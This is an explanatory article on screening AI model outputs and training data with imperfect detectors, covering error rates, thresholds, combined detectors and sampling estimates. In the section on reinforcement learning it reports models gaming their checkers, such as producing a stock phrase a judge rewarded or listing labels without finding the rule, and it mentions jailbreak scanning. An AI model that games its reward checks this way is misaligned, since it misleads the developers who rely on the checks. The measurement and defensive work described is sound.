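# Accepting AI outputs and training data screened by imperfect detectors

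## The decision to accept or reject, and its terms

Screening means running a check over a large pool of items and keeping those it does not reject. Developers of language models screen training documents and the model's answers, and evaluators screen outputs to count how many are correct or safe. Every such check lets some bad material through and discards some good material, so someone has to decide whether what remains is fit to use.

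A developer might have 10,000 model outputs, of which 500 are bad, for example because they contain instructions the model should have refused to give. A detector flags 400 of the bad outputs and 950 of the 9,500 good ones. After the developer discards everything flagged, 8,650 outputs remain, including 100 bad ones that nobody has identified. The developer can use the remaining outputs as they are, tighten the check and lose more good outputs, or pay people to read all 8,650.

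| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,550 | 950 (false alarms) | 9,500 |
| Bad | 100 (misses) | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

A *bad item* is an output or document that has the property the detector looks for and should be rejected. A *detector* is anything that flags items as bad, such as a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a suite of software tests, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), a second language model acting as judge, or a person. A *miss* is a bad item that is accepted, and a *false alarm* is a good item that the detector flags.

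The rows of the table give two rates that describe the detector. *Sensitivity*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bad items that it flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of good items that it leaves alone, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. *Prevalence*, the share of bad items before any screening, describes the pool and not the detector; here it is 5%. The developer cares most about two further figures. *Coverage* is the share of all items accepted, 86.5% in this case, and *residual contamination* is the share of bad items among those accepted, 100 in 8,650 or about 1.2%. The *screening-error model* is the pair of equations that yields coverage and residual contamination from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. (Machine-learning papers also use "contamination" for the presence of evaluation questions in training data. That is a different problem,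 and *test-set leakage* is the clearer name for it.)

Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs are bad, and a developer who knew that for every output would not need a detector. In practice, the developer estimates the detector's error rates or chooses its settings using a *calibration sample*, a smaller set of items with trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a calibration sample of responses graded by both people and a language-model judge. The judge's two error rates are the fraction of responses people called wrong that the judge called right, and the fraction people called right that the judge called wrong.

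This way of reasoning is much older than language models. Sensitivity and specificity come from medical testing, and go back to early twentieth-century blood tests for syphilis. The decision to accept or reject comes from factory inspection. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* credits Dodge and Romig with popularizing the method, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

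### From a score to a flag

Many detectors produce a number, and a separate rule turns the number into a verdict. For example, garak is an open-source scanner that sends known attacks to a language model. Its detectors score each response, and an evaluator compares the score with a cut-off. By default, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a "hit", meaning that the attack worked. Such a cut-off is the *threshold*, the detector score above which an item is flagged and rejected. The default of 0.5 has no special significance, and a different threshold would give a different table.

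The choice of threshold matters because the scores of good and bad items overlap. A news report about a poisoning shares much of its vocabulary with a recipe for poison, and a classifier might give both a score of 0.6, in which case no threshold can separate them. If the developer in the example lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 450 of the bad outputs, misses fall from 100 to 50, but false alarms might rise from 950 to 1,900. Raising the threshold does the reverse, so the developer needs a better detector to reduce both kinds of error. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes the same tradeoff for medical tests on which a high reading counts as positive. With a higher threshold, fewer patients test positive and those who do are more likely to be ill, but the test misses more of the patients who are ill.

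A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these exchanges together. The horizontal axis is the share of good items flagged, which is one minus specificity, and the vertical axis is sensitivity. Each point on the curve is one threshold applied to the same items. The original setting in the example lies 10% across and 80% up, and the lowered threshold lies 20% across and 90% up. At the bottom left the detector flags nothing, and at the top right it flags everything. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, flagging every bad item and no good ones. A detector whose scores carry no information gives a straight diagonal, since it flags good and bad items at the same rate at every threshold. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives the usual one-number summary, the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for a perfect detector.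 The area is of limited help in picking a threshold because it includes settings the developer would never use. A developer who cannot accept losing more than 10% of the good items needs only the part of the curve from 0% to 10% on the horizontal axis.

The curve also doesn't determine which cut-off to use, because the best one depends on the purpose of the test (*Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*). A clinician who wants to send every possible case for further investigation will accept many false alarms, but one who is about to give a diagnosis will not.

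Some detectors have no adjustable threshold. A test suite either passes or fails a program, so it has a single pair of miss and false-alarm rates, and changing them requires rewriting the check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use when they train models by reward, and in several of these studies a configuration detail acts as a threshold. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Since all of these answers were correct, the strictest configuration raised a false alarm on nearly half of them. In software, the obvious way to reduce misses is to add tests, but defective tests can replace misses with false alarms. In one of the surveyed studies, a language model wrote the additional tests, and 61.9%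 of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Gupta and Joshi also find a rough pattern in whether checkers wrongly accept or wrongly reject. Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs whose bugs no test exercises. Language-model judges also tend to err by accepting, though not all do. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that what a checker tests and who built it matter more than its type.

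### What acceptance feeds

How much harm a miss does depends on how the accepted items are used. In an evaluation, they count toward a reported score, which is often just the share accepted. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are exam answers and the detector is a judge that rejects wrong ones. If the model answered 95% correctly, the judge's 100 misses add wrong answers to the score and its 950 false alarms remove right ones, so the score is only 86.5%. If the model answered half correctly, the same judge would accept 1,000 wrong answers and reject 500 right ones, and the score would be 55%. The true gap of 45 points between the two models would shrink to 31.5. Lee and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally for imperfect judges that are better than chance, with raw scores too high for poor models and too low for good ones.

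Safety evaluations usually report the share of responses flagged, called the attack success rate, so a successful attack that the detector misses makes the model look safer than it is. For this reason, *When Scanners Lie* (2026) treats automated attack testing as a measurement problem. It examines how far the reported success rate depends on the evaluator that scores the responses, as well as on the model under attack.

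When accepted items go into a training set, the next model can learn from the detector's misses. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) raise this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for reasoning models, whose developers generate many solutions to each problem and keep the ones that pass a check. Wrong solutions that pass enter the data labelled as right. The effect can be worse in reinforcement learning, where the check's verdict is the reward. A miss then rewards the model for a wrong answer, and the model learns to give more answers like it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward goes up during training while correctness goes down. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, a language-model judge gave credit to stock opening phrases, and by the end of training 94.26% of the model's outputs had become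 "Thought Process:". A miss rate measured before training would have given little warning of this, because training made the model produce more of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepted.

The third destination is a user, whom a miss can harm directly, as when a program passes its tests, goes into service and turns out to have a bug. At the example's residual contamination, about one answer in 87 would be bad. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a bad answer does, which Stroebl and colleagues vary from zero to eight times the benefit of a correct solution. They find that when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the best policy for a weak model can be to make no attempt. False alarms matter much less here than in evaluation, where rejecting a good answer makes the reported number wrong, because the system can usually generate another answer.

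### Which class is "positive"

In medicine, a positive result means that the test has found the disease, so "positive" means bad. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* follows this usage and defines a true positive as a response in which the detector correctly found the failure it was looking for. Papers on verifiers and judges tend to do the opposite, because they test for correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and Stroebl and colleagues define a false positive as the acceptance of an incorrect answer, which in screening terms is a miss. Lee and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the chance that a judge passes a correct answer, which in screening terms is specificity.

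| Screening term | Where "positive" means bad | Where "positive" means correct |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | False negative | False positive |
| False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| Sensitivity | True positive rate; "hit recall" in garak | True negative rate; "specificity" in Lee and colleagues |
| Specificity | True negative rate; "pass recall" in garak | True positive rate, or recall; "sensitivity" in Lee and colleagues |
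| Residual contamination | One minus "pass precision" in garak | One minus precision |

Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with a false-positive rate of 2.0% that rejects 39.2% of correct responses. A false positive here is an incorrect response that the model accepts. In medical usage, where a positive result means a problem was detected, the model's sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 60.8%. A reader used to the medical terms would misread the 2.0% as the share of correct responses the model rejects.

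Precision depends on the mix of good and bad items in the test set, so a figure from a benchmark with many bad items does not apply to a pool with few. "Coverage" can mean the share of items accepted, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses it for the probability that at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct.

### What the detector looks for and what matters

Even if the detector made no errors, flagging all 500 bad outputs and none of the others, the remaining 9,500 could still include harmful ones. "Bad" has so far meant having the property that the detector looks for, and that property is usually a proxy, something easier to check than what people care about. One of garak's detectors searches responses for the literal tag "DAN", which a well-known jailbreak prompt tells the model to print. It finds the tag every time, but a response that complies with the harmful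 request and leaves out the tag still passes. garak acknowledges this limitation in detectors of this type, and treats a low score as a sign of cases that the detector does not yet cover. Filters for training data have the same problem when they screen for documents that merely resemble biological-threat material.

A proof checker can establish that a proof of a formal statement is correct, but it is only a proxy for whether the original problem has been solved. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning detectors with no misses, because a proof that the checker verifies is certain to be correct. Gupta and Joshi disagree. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the person or model that translated the original problem into that statement may have translated it badly. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that lists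 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, including vacuous statements.

Training against a checker can widen the gap between what it tests and what the developer wants. In a logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker had made no mistake by its own standard. Similarly, whether to accept a correct final answer that rests on faulty steps depends on whether the developer wants correct answers or sound reasoning, and no error rate can settle which they should want.

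Better labels narrow the gap but don't close it, because labels rest on proxies too. Of the programs from untuned base models that a longer test suite rejected, 15.3% had passed the original tests of MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. When researchers inspected such programs, only about half were actually wrong; the longer suite had wrongly rejected the rest. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

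A sensitivity of 80% therefore means that the detector flags 80% of the outputs the labellers called bad. If 60 of the 9,500 outputs labelled good were actually harmful, and the detector flagged them no more often than the rest, 54 of them would be accepted along with the 100 known misses. The true share of harmful material among the accepted outputs would be about 1.8%, but the estimate from the calibration sample would still be 1.2%.

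## Calculating what passes an imperfect screen

A developer who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, and has a fair idea of how common bad items are, can work out what screening will leave behind without labelling the whole pool. Let π stand for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Bad items make up a share π of the pool and the detector misses 1 − Se of them, so misses make up π(1 − Se) of the pool. Good items make up 1 − π, and the detector leaves a share Sp of those alone. Adding the two groups gives coverage, C:

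C = π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp

Residual contamination, r, is the bad part of that sum divided by the whole:

r = π(1 − Se) / C

These two equations make up the screening-error model. They apply however the detector works, as long as the three rates are correct for the pool being screened.

A somewhat better detector has the same sensitivity as before, 80%, but a specificity of 95%. Of the same 10,000 outputs, 500 of them bad, it misses 100 bad ones and passes 9,025 good ones, so the developer accepts 9,125 outputs, of which 1.1% are bad. If the developer lowers the threshold until sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 80%, 7,625 outputs pass, of which 25, or 0.33%, are bad. The lower threshold also rejects 1,425 more good outputs, or 19 for each extra bad one caught.

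| Prevalence | Se | Sp | Bad accepted | Good accepted | Coverage | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 100 | 9,025 | 91.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 25 | 7,600 | 76.3% | 0.33% |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 600 | 6,650 | 72.5% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 150 | 5,600 | 57.5% | 2.6% |

### The odds form

The effect of the detector is easier to see if we divide the accepted bad items by the accepted good ones instead of by the total. Coverage then drops out:

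r/(1 − r) = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − Se)/Sp]

The left side is the odds that an accepted item is bad. The first bracket on the right is the odds before screening, which are 1 to 19 at 5% prevalence. The second bracket contains only the detector's error rates, and medical statisticians call it the negative likelihood ratio. It is 0.21 at the first setting and about 0.06 at the second. Whatever the odds were before, screening therefore cuts them to roughly a fifth at the first setting and a sixteenth at the second.

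Sensitivity affects this ratio far more than specificity does. In the first setting, eliminating false alarms entirely would only lower the ratio from 0.21 to 0.20, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 85% would lower it to 0.16. When sensitivity is high, a small error in measuring it can cause a large error in the estimate of r, because a detector with 98% sensitivity lets through twice as many bad items as one with 99%.

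Screening reduces contamination only if the detector's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. For a detector that flags 30% of bad items and 30% of good ones, they add up to exactly 1, so discarding the flagged items shrinks the pool by 30% but leaves the proportion of bad items unchanged.

### Average outgoing quality

Factory inspectors have long calculated r, which they call *average outgoing quality*. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, define it as the number of defective components leaving inspection divided by the number accepted. According to ASTM, the standards organisation, it depends on the percentage of defectives coming in (π) and the proportion of them that inspection screens out (Se).

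But the factory version usually involves sampling, which gives it a property that a detector run over model outputs lacks. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans for the Bell telephone system. In plans that control average outgoing quality, an inspector examines a sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough defective items. If it contains too many, the inspector checks the whole lot and removes every defective item.

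The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through an example with lots of 2,000 items, where a lot passes if a sample of 50 contains at most two defectives. When 1% of incoming items are defective, nearly every lot passes and slightly under 1% of outgoing items are defective. At 5% incoming, about half the lots pass and 2.6% of outgoing items are defective. At 15%, hardly any lot passes, so inspectors remove the defectives from almost all of them and only about 0.2% of outgoing items are defective. The average outgoing defect rate never exceeds about 2.7%, no matter how bad the incoming lots are. This maximum is called the average outgoing quality limit, a concept that the American Society for Quality credits to Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories.

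If a developer only discards flagged outputs, a bad pool doesn't trigger a full reading, so r has no such limit and keeps rising with prevalence.

The factory limit assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), objected that this ignores considerable evidence that most inspection is error prone. Khan and Duffuaa calculate what happens when inspectors miss 15% of defectives, wrongly reject 1% of good items, or do both. Misses worsen outgoing quality at every incoming defect rate, because even a fully inspected lot keeps some of its defectives.

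Wrongly rejecting good items improves outgoing quality because the false alarms cause more lots to fail and undergo full inspection. In the screening-error model, where a false alarm only removes a good item, it has the opposite effect and raises r slightly. A developer who borrows factory results should therefore check what happens to rejected material before assuming those results apply.

### The same detector in a different pool

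If 30% of the 10,000 outputs are bad instead of 5%, the same detector at the first setting passes 7,250 outputs, of which 600, or 8.3%, are bad. To reduce residual contamination to 0.1% with specificity still at 95%, a developer would need a sensitivity of about 98.2% in the original pool and 99.8% in this one.

Prevalence also changes the share of flagged outputs that are bad. At 5% prevalence the detector flags 875 outputs, of which 46% are bad; at 30% it flags 2,750, of which 87% are bad. This dependence is called the *base-rate effect*. People often overlook it because "the detector is right 87% of the time when it flags something" sounds like a fact about the detector alone.

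An unusually clean measurement of the effect comes from financial data. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, study datasets that researchers build by running a detector over candidates and keeping whatever it flags. They call the flagged items "accepted", so acceptance in their paper is the reverse of acceptance here, and the contamination consists of false alarms instead of misses. The arithmetic is the same with the two piles swapped. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real, is

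πSe / [πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)]

where π is now the share of real events among the candidates. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Huang and colleagues used a detector that looked for sudden price moves in futures on the S&P 500 share index, which were supposed to mark economic announcements. Normally nobody can tell which items in such a dataset are false, but here they could check every flagged item against an independent record, the official release dates. They compared three pools of candidate times.

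| Candidate pool | Candidates | Share that were real announcements | Flagged | Flagged but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 (0%) |
| First Friday of each month (payroll figures) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 (9.0%) |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 (81.7%) |

Averaging the detector's precision on the first two pools would have predicted a precision of 0.955 in the third. Bayes' rule gave 0.177, and the measured precision was 0.183. Across all three pools combined, 59% of the flagged items were flagged wrongly, but that figure doesn't match the share in any single pool.

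The Bayes calculation used the third pool's own prevalence and sensitivity, which a researcher without the official dates would not have had. The detector's sensitivity also varied, from 90% on Federal Reserve meetings to about 66% in the third pool. But using 90% still gives a predicted precision of about 0.23, which is far closer to the true value than 0.955 is. Having a roughly correct prevalence mattered much more than knowing the exact sensitivity.

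The first two pools gave so little warning because they contained few false candidates to test the detector on. The Federal Reserve pool contained none, so even a detector that flagged everything would have had perfect precision there. The actual detector had a serious scaling error. It flagged price moves larger than ten standard deviations, but it compared a two-minute move with the standard deviation for one second, so it would flag about 36% of periods in which prices moved at random. In a simulation where 2% of candidates were real, its precision was 0.053. A correctly scaled detector with a cut-off of only three standard deviations reached 0.882.

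Huang and colleagues studied one financial instrument and one type of detector, and much of the 81.7% is due to the scaling mistake, so there is no reason to expect an error of the same size when screening model outputs. The only general lesson is the formula, which they do not claim is new. If any figures transfer from one pool to another, they are sensitivity and specificity, so a detector's developer should report those two rates separately and let each user supply their own prevalence.

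Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, report results this way for factory inspection, where software sharpens an image and either returns it automatically or sends it to a person. They measure the share of defective images returned and the share of clean images returned, then weight the two by the defect rate expected in use, which gives the same sum as C. Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of items but not for a change in the error rates themselves. On kinds of defect that Yang and Wang held back for testing, the detector picked up less than a quarter of the defect in 81% to 90% of cases, against a target of at most 15%.

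### Contamination can bias a result in either direction

Contamination can exaggerate an effect as well as add noise, and Huang and colleagues found an example in their own data. An effect that shows up in a contaminated dataset may therefore be larger than the true effect.

They first measured the average price move five seconds after each event, counted in the direction the price eventually took. It was 0.79 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for the official announcements and 0.48 for the detector's dataset, so contamination had weakened the effect, as one would expect. To see how quickly prices react, they then divided the early move by the average size of the move two hours later. This ratio was 0.068 for the official announcements and 0.082 for the detector's dataset, so contamination had made the reaction look faster than it was.

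An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose real events produce an early move of 2 and a final move of 10, for a ratio of 0.20, and false events produce an early move of 1 and a final move of 3. In an equal mixture, the average early move falls 25%, from 2 to 1.5, while the average final move falls 35%, from 10 to 6.5, so the ratio rises to 0.23.

The direction of the bias depends on how large the moves in false events are compared with those in real ones. An analyst can't measure this without knowing which events are false, and an analyst who knew that could remove them. In this dataset, 61% of events were false, but their moves averaged only 59% of the size of the real ones, so their weight in a statistic scaled by the size of the moves was a little under half.

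The detector had also selected false events because prices happened to move sharply, so they looked somewhat like real events and weren't a random sample of ordinary trading. Bad model outputs that pass a screen are selected too, because they are the ones the detector scored as harmless. A developer who uses the accepted outputs to estimate something, such as how two models differ, shouldn't assume that the remaining contamination makes the estimate conservative.

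### Combining detectors

Running a second detector and rejecting anything that either one flags can catch more bad items. A bad item then gets through only if both detectors miss it. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 80%, so that each misses 100 of the 500 bad outputs. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given bad output is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and about 20 get through. If both detectors miss exactly the same outputs, 100 get through, the same number as with one detector.

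Most real pairs of detectors probably fall somewhere in between. When both have a miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both detectors miss a bad output is 0.12, so 60 bad outputs remain, three times as many as if their misses were independent. The table shows the results when each detector also has 95% specificity and false alarms are as correlated as misses.

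| | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reject if either flags** | | | |
| Bad accepted | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Good accepted | 8,574 | 8,799 | 9,025 |
| Residual contamination | 0.23% | 0.68% | 1.1% |
| **Reject only if both flag** | | | |
| Bad accepted | 180 | 140 | 100 |
| Good accepted | 9,476 | 9,251 | 9,025 |
| Residual contamination | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

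The share of bad items that passes two detectors depends on how correlated their misses are on those items. Their agreement on a mixed pool is a poor guide to this, because they can agree on nearly everything just by both recognising the easy cases. A developer needs to run both detectors on the same labelled bad items and count how many both miss. If each detector misses 20% of 200 such items, the expected number of joint misses is 8 if the misses are independent, and a count of 24 would indicate a correlation of 0.5.

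Shared blind spots also limit what a third or fourth detector can add. Suppose 50 of the 500 bad outputs are in a language that none of the detectors handles, and each detector misses another 50 at random from the remaining 450. Each still has a sensitivity of 80%. Two detectors together miss about 56 bad outputs and three miss about 51, but adding more with the same blind spot can't bring the total below 50. In the extreme case of running one detector twice, the second run repeats every miss if the detector always gives the same score to the same text.

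Rejecting an item only when both detectors flag it keeps more good material but lets more bad material through. Developers of training data sometimes choose this trade-off. *FLUX* (2026), a preprint by the developers of a system for preparing web text, describes discarding a document only when two quality classifiers both score it too low. From one web crawl, the developers kept 50 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 40 billion for DCLM, an established pipeline that uses one of the two classifiers.

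The two pipelines also extract and clean text differently, so the combination rule doesn't account for the whole difference. When the developers added the second classifier, they also had to make the first one stricter. With DCLM's original threshold, the pair kept many documents, but the resulting models scored worse on benchmarks. The developers judged quality by these scores and didn't count how many bad documents got in.

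A *cascade* can unintentionally lower sensitivity in the same way. Typically, a detector that is cheap to run examines everything, and a more expensive one, or a person, examines only what the first one flags. At the first setting of the example, people would read 875 outputs instead of 10,000. Even if they made no mistakes, they could only confirm the 400 bad outputs and restore the 475 good ones. The 100 bad outputs that the detector missed would still be accepted because nobody looked at them, so residual contamination would fall only from 1.1% to 1.04%.

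The developer can fix this by making the first stage more sensitive. With the second setting, people would read 2,375 outputs, but only 25 bad ones would get through, and the reviewers would restore every good output that the first-stage detector had flagged. A low threshold is therefore much more practical when people check the flagged outputs than when the developer discards them.

### Rates and counts

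Residual contamination is a proportion, and a tiny proportion of a huge pool can be a lot of items. DCLM kept 3.8 trillion tokens of web text, which is 3.8 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Suppose a developer screens a pool of that size in which one document in 100,000 contains dangerous instructions. A detector with 80% sensitivity misses 7,600 of the 38,000 dangerous documents. If its specificity is 95%, residual contamination is only about two in a million. Whether 7,600 documents are negligible depends on how many a model needs to see to learn the instructions, which can't be determined from the proportion.

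The number of bad items accepted from a pool of N is Nπ(1 − Se), which doesn't depend on specificity or on how much good material the developer adds afterwards. If the developer in the running example mixed 10,000 clean outputs into the accepted 9,125, residual contamination would fall from 1.1% to about 0.5%, but all 100 bad outputs would remain. This dilution would reduce the error in a benchmark score, which is itself a proportion, but it wouldn't reduce the danger if each bad output were, for example, a working exploit that someone could copy.

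Counts also accumulate over time. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer, a detector with 80% sensitivity lets through 200 harmful answers a day. A developer who wants no more than 10 a day would need 99% sensitivity, even though the contamination rate at 80% is only about two in 100,000.

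## Measuring how much a detector misses

The screening-error model needs a sensitivity, a specificity and a prevalence, and a developer has to estimate all three from items whose true status someone has checked. Sensitivity is the hardest to estimate because it depends on bad items, which are scarce, and especially on those the detector didn't flag, which nobody has an obvious reason to read.

### Starting from labelled bad items

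Suppose people collect 50 bad outputs without looking at the detector's verdicts, and the detector flags 40 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but a different 50 bad outputs would probably have given a different estimate. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples, runs from about 66% to 90%.

In the running example of 10,000 outputs, 500 of them bad, the detector misses 170 bad outputs if its sensitivity is 0.66, the low end of the interval, and 50 if it is 0.90, the high end. With specificity at 95%, residual contamination is 1.8% and 0.55% respectively, so the developer knows it only to within a factor of about three. Adding labels narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. If the detector caught 400 of 500 labelled bad outputs, the interval would still run from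 0.76 to 0.83.

Specificity is easier to estimate because good items are plentiful. If the detector leaves 190 of 200 good outputs unflagged, the interval for specificity runs from 0.91 to 0.98. Across that interval, residual contamination falls only from 1.14% to 1.07%.

For prevalence, the direct method is to read a random sample of the whole pool. Finding 50 bad outputs in 1,000 gives an interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%, and the same reading supplies 50 labelled bad items for estimating sensitivity. A cheaper method starts from the share of items that the detector flags, F, and uses the detector's error rates to work backwards:

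π = [F − (1 − Sp)] / [Se − (1 − Sp)]

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which also corrects reported scores. In the example, the detector flags 8.75% of outputs, and the formula returns the correct 5%. But the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. Using a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.95 would raise the estimate to almost 9%, and using 0.91 would make it negative.

The problem gets worse as bad items get rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model as the labeller to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured violations will be false. So they tune the labeller mainly to avoid false alarms when measuring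 prevalence, although a developer who is screening would usually worry more about misses.

### When only flagged items get labels

People labelled the 50 bad outputs above while ignoring the detector's verdicts. In practice, most labels come from reviewing flagged outputs. If people read only the 875 flagged outputs in the example, they find 400 bad ones and 475 good ones. The detector flagged every output in this labelled set, good or bad, so its sensitivity looks like 100% and its specificity looks like zero.

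Medical researchers call it *verification bias* when patients who test positive are more likely to have the decisive follow-up test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 in 55, or 91%.

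The standard correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the full group. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The scan therefore caught 67 of about 117 cases, so its sensitivity falls to 57%, while its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

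The correction is unbiased, or nearly so, but it depends on very few patients. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the normal scans instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case among the patients who had the follow-up would have reduced it to 70%.

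The correction also assumes that the checked items in each group are typical of that group. This assumption fails when the labels on accepted outputs come from user complaints, because users complain only about failures they notice and have a reason to report.

A subtler version of the bias arises when flagged and accepted items get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. A developer who gives flagged outputs to experts and accepted ones to a cheap model judge makes the same mistake. If the judge overlooks what the experts would have caught, the detector seems to miss less than it does.

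Verification bias is common even where researchers know about it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

### Reading a sample of the accepted pile

People can estimate how much a detector misses by reading a random sample of the items it accepted. Lawyers in the United States routinely do this when their side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. They search millions of files with keywords or a classifier, then read a random sample of the files the search didn't select. They call this an *elusion test*, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. In screening, the equivalent rate estimates residual contamination.

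In the running example, the accepted pile holds 9,125 outputs, 100 of them bad. A reader who checks 1,000 of the accepted outputs should find about 11 bad ones, which gives an interval of 50 to 180 misses in the whole pile. If people have also read the flagged outputs and confirmed 400 as bad, sensitivity lies between 400 in 580 and 400 in 450, or 0.69 to 0.89. This is hardly more precise than the estimate from the original 50 labelled bad outputs.

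A low elusion rate doesn't by itself mean the search worked. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through a case in which reviewers sample 1,078 documents from the discarded pile and find 3 relevant ones. That implies the pile contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents. The search had found about 4,000, so its sensitivity was between 83% and 99%.

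In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case whose July 2023 order FindLaw reproduces, the elusion rate was lower, with 2 relevant documents in a sample of 2,397. But the discarded pile had grown to 662,502 documents, so the order estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained in it. The 95% interval is roughly 70 to 2,000. The redone searches had produced only 54 documents. If those were everything the searches found, their sensitivity was about 9%.

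Another search term then turned up 28 documents, all relevant. The special master, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, saw a reason to doubt the sample in that it contained none of the 28. This reasoning is weak, since a random sample of that size would contain only 0.1 of them on average. His better argument was that the pile was inflated by perhaps hundreds of thousands of emails that should never have been in it, which diluted the elusion rate.

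### When the sample contains no bad items

A sample with no bad items in it still allows some bad items in the pile. If a share p of the accepted items is bad, one random item is good with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If we read 300 accepted outputs and find none bad, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% are bad.

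In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a slow simulator of reactor accidents, and built a screen that rejects predictions too far from the training data. The screen accepted about 37% of 550 test scenarios, or roughly 202, and none of the accepted predictions failed by their criterion. About 3.8% of predictions fail without the screen, so 202 chosen at random would have included around 8 failures. The screen evidently helps, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3/202, or 1.5%. They also found no failures when they repeated the test with four versions of the network, but they used the same scenarios each time, so the results don't count as 800 independent trials.

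The bound applies to sensitivity too. A detector that catches 50 of 50 labelled bad items has a sensitivity of at least about 94%, and supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 bad items without a miss. A single miss raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so the developer would then need about 470. (A developer who picked the threshold by looking at the same items can't use the bound to certify it.)

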